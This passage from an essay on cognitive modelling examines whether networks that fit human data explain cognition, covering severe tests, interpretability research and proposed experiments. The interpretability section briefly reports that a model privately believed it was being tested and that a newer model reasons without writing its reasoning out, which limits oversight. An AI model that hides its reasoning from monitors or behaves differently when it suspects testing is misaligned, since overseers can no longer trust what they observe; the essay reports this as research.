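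Psychologists learn more from that finding than from the hybrid's success, because it shows where a theory is wrong. But the finding describes the pattern of people's answers, not the steps by which they reach them. Lake and colleagues say that their two training stages are a way to build a model, not a hypothesis about how people acquire their assumptions.

### From "predicts like" to "works like"

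Researchers who treat a well-fitting network as an explanation often rely on an argument that Guest and Martin put into logical form:

1. If a model does what people do, it will correlate with data from people.
2. This model correlates with data from people.
3. Therefore this model does what people do.

The conclusion does not follow, because something else could have produced the correlation. Logicians call this error affirming the consequent. The argument would be valid if the first premise were reversed, so that any model that correlates does what people do, but that premise would be false. Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks with identical faces, one run by clockwork and the other by a microchip. An observer can read the time from either clock and use one to predict the other perfectly, but taking one apart reveals nothing about how the other works.

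Scientists rarely claim that a good fit proves a network works like people, but it may make a shared mechanism more likely. How much more likely depends on how often a different mechanism would fit equally well. Suppose a researcher starts with a 20% belief that a network works like people, and that a network that did so would pass a certain test 90% of the time. A pass raises the belief to only 22% if networks that work differently would pass 80% of the time, but to 69% if they would pass 10% of the time. Bowers and colleagues use the philosopher Deborah Mayo's term "severe" for tests that a false model would probably fail, as in the second case.

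Flexible networks make severe tests hard to find. Guest and Martin quote Massaro's 1988 complaint that a single connectionist model could simulate results that implied mutually exclusive psychological processes. If a network would have fitted the opposite result just as well, its fit to the actual result is weak evidence about people.

Researchers who count a match with human behaviour in a network's favour seldom count a mismatch against it, even when the mismatch is superhuman memory. Guest and Martin made this point about a network that labelled a panda a gibbon. Modellers may reasonably set aside some differences, as McClelland did when he simplified his networks to make an idea clearer, but they need to say beforehand which ones. Centaur's ability to recall 256 digits matters a great deal if it is a theory of memory, but very little if it is a tool for finding gaps in theories.

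### How far interpretability has answered the charge of opacity

McCloskey complained that nobody knew how the networks worked. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside trained networks, have since worked this out for some abilities. For example, Yang, Webb and colleagues found a three-step mechanism in Llama 3 for patterns like "wo fe wo". This is the kind of explanation McCloskey wanted, although it covers only one task.

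Explaining a whole network has proved much harder. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, long aimed to break networks down into understandable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 18 months, and describing models at other levels of abstraction. Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better than fully describing its mechanisms. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

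*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do the translation. One copy of a language model turns a pattern of activation into a written description, a second copy tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. In tests on Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they sometimes revealed that a model believed it was being tested when it had not said so. But training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so researchers have to check them by other methods. Even from an accurate description, a psychologist learns only what a state represents, not how the network arrived at it or what it does next. Lindsey does not consider such tools reliable enough to be the main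 defence against unsafe behaviour.

Some researchers are more hopeful. Many in the field had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units, partly because one unit in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire, that they misread the evidence. Hardly any units in InceptionV1's last layer had made sense, but after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. If this holds for other networks, much of their opacity came from old designs and weak tools. Even if researchers knew what each unit responds to, they would still have to work out how millions of units combine to produce an answer.

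It is therefore no longer true that every ability of every network is opaque, but whole language models are still largely opaque. Psychologists can't solve this problem by reading the reasoning a model writes out. According to Lindsey, the newest Claude model, Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

Interpretability can establish that a network uses a certain mechanism, and if McGrath and colleagues are right, researchers can often describe that mechanism in psychological terms. Psychologists also need to know whether people use the same mechanism, and only experiments on people can show this.

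### Experiments that would turn a fit into an explanation

One kind of experiment can show why a network fits behaviour. Researchers would train many networks that share a proposed principle but differ in everything else, then remove the principle and keep the rest. If the human-like result appears only when the principle is present, they can attribute the result to it. Plaut and Shallice carried out the first step for deep dyslexia. Running the full experiment with a model the size of Centaur would be extremely expensive.

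Another kind of test compares rival mechanisms. In 2020 Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte created images that different networks classified differently, and asked people what they saw. Nearly all the networks agreed with people on ordinary handwritten digits, but they could not all do so on the new images. The network closest to people's judgments was one that recognises a digit by working out how well each possible digit would account for the image. This is a severe test in Mayo's sense, and it relies on networks' ability to make predictions for any image, which Golan and colleagues emphasise.

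The most informative experiments would use a mechanism found inside the network to predict something new about people. In Llama 3, some components predict that the first item comes next, and others retrieve that item. If people also separate these steps, then someone under a heavy memory load should sometimes know that the first word has to be repeated but forget which word it was. If people instead store each sequence as a whole, they should tend to forget both together. Confirming the network's prediction would count for more than another gain in predictive accuracy, especially if the researchers had published the prediction beforehand.

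Researchers can also switch off a component of the network, record which abilities suffer, and check whether the same abilities suffer together in patients with brain damage or in volunteers whose brain activity they briefly disrupt with magnetic pulses. One matching pair of deficits would prove little, since different mechanisms can break down in similar ways. Coincidence would be a much less plausible explanation if many abilities failed together in both the network and people, and many others survived in both. Small networks like Lake and colleagues' hybrids suit this work better than Centaur does, because researchers train them from scratch and can repeat the training with one assumption changed.
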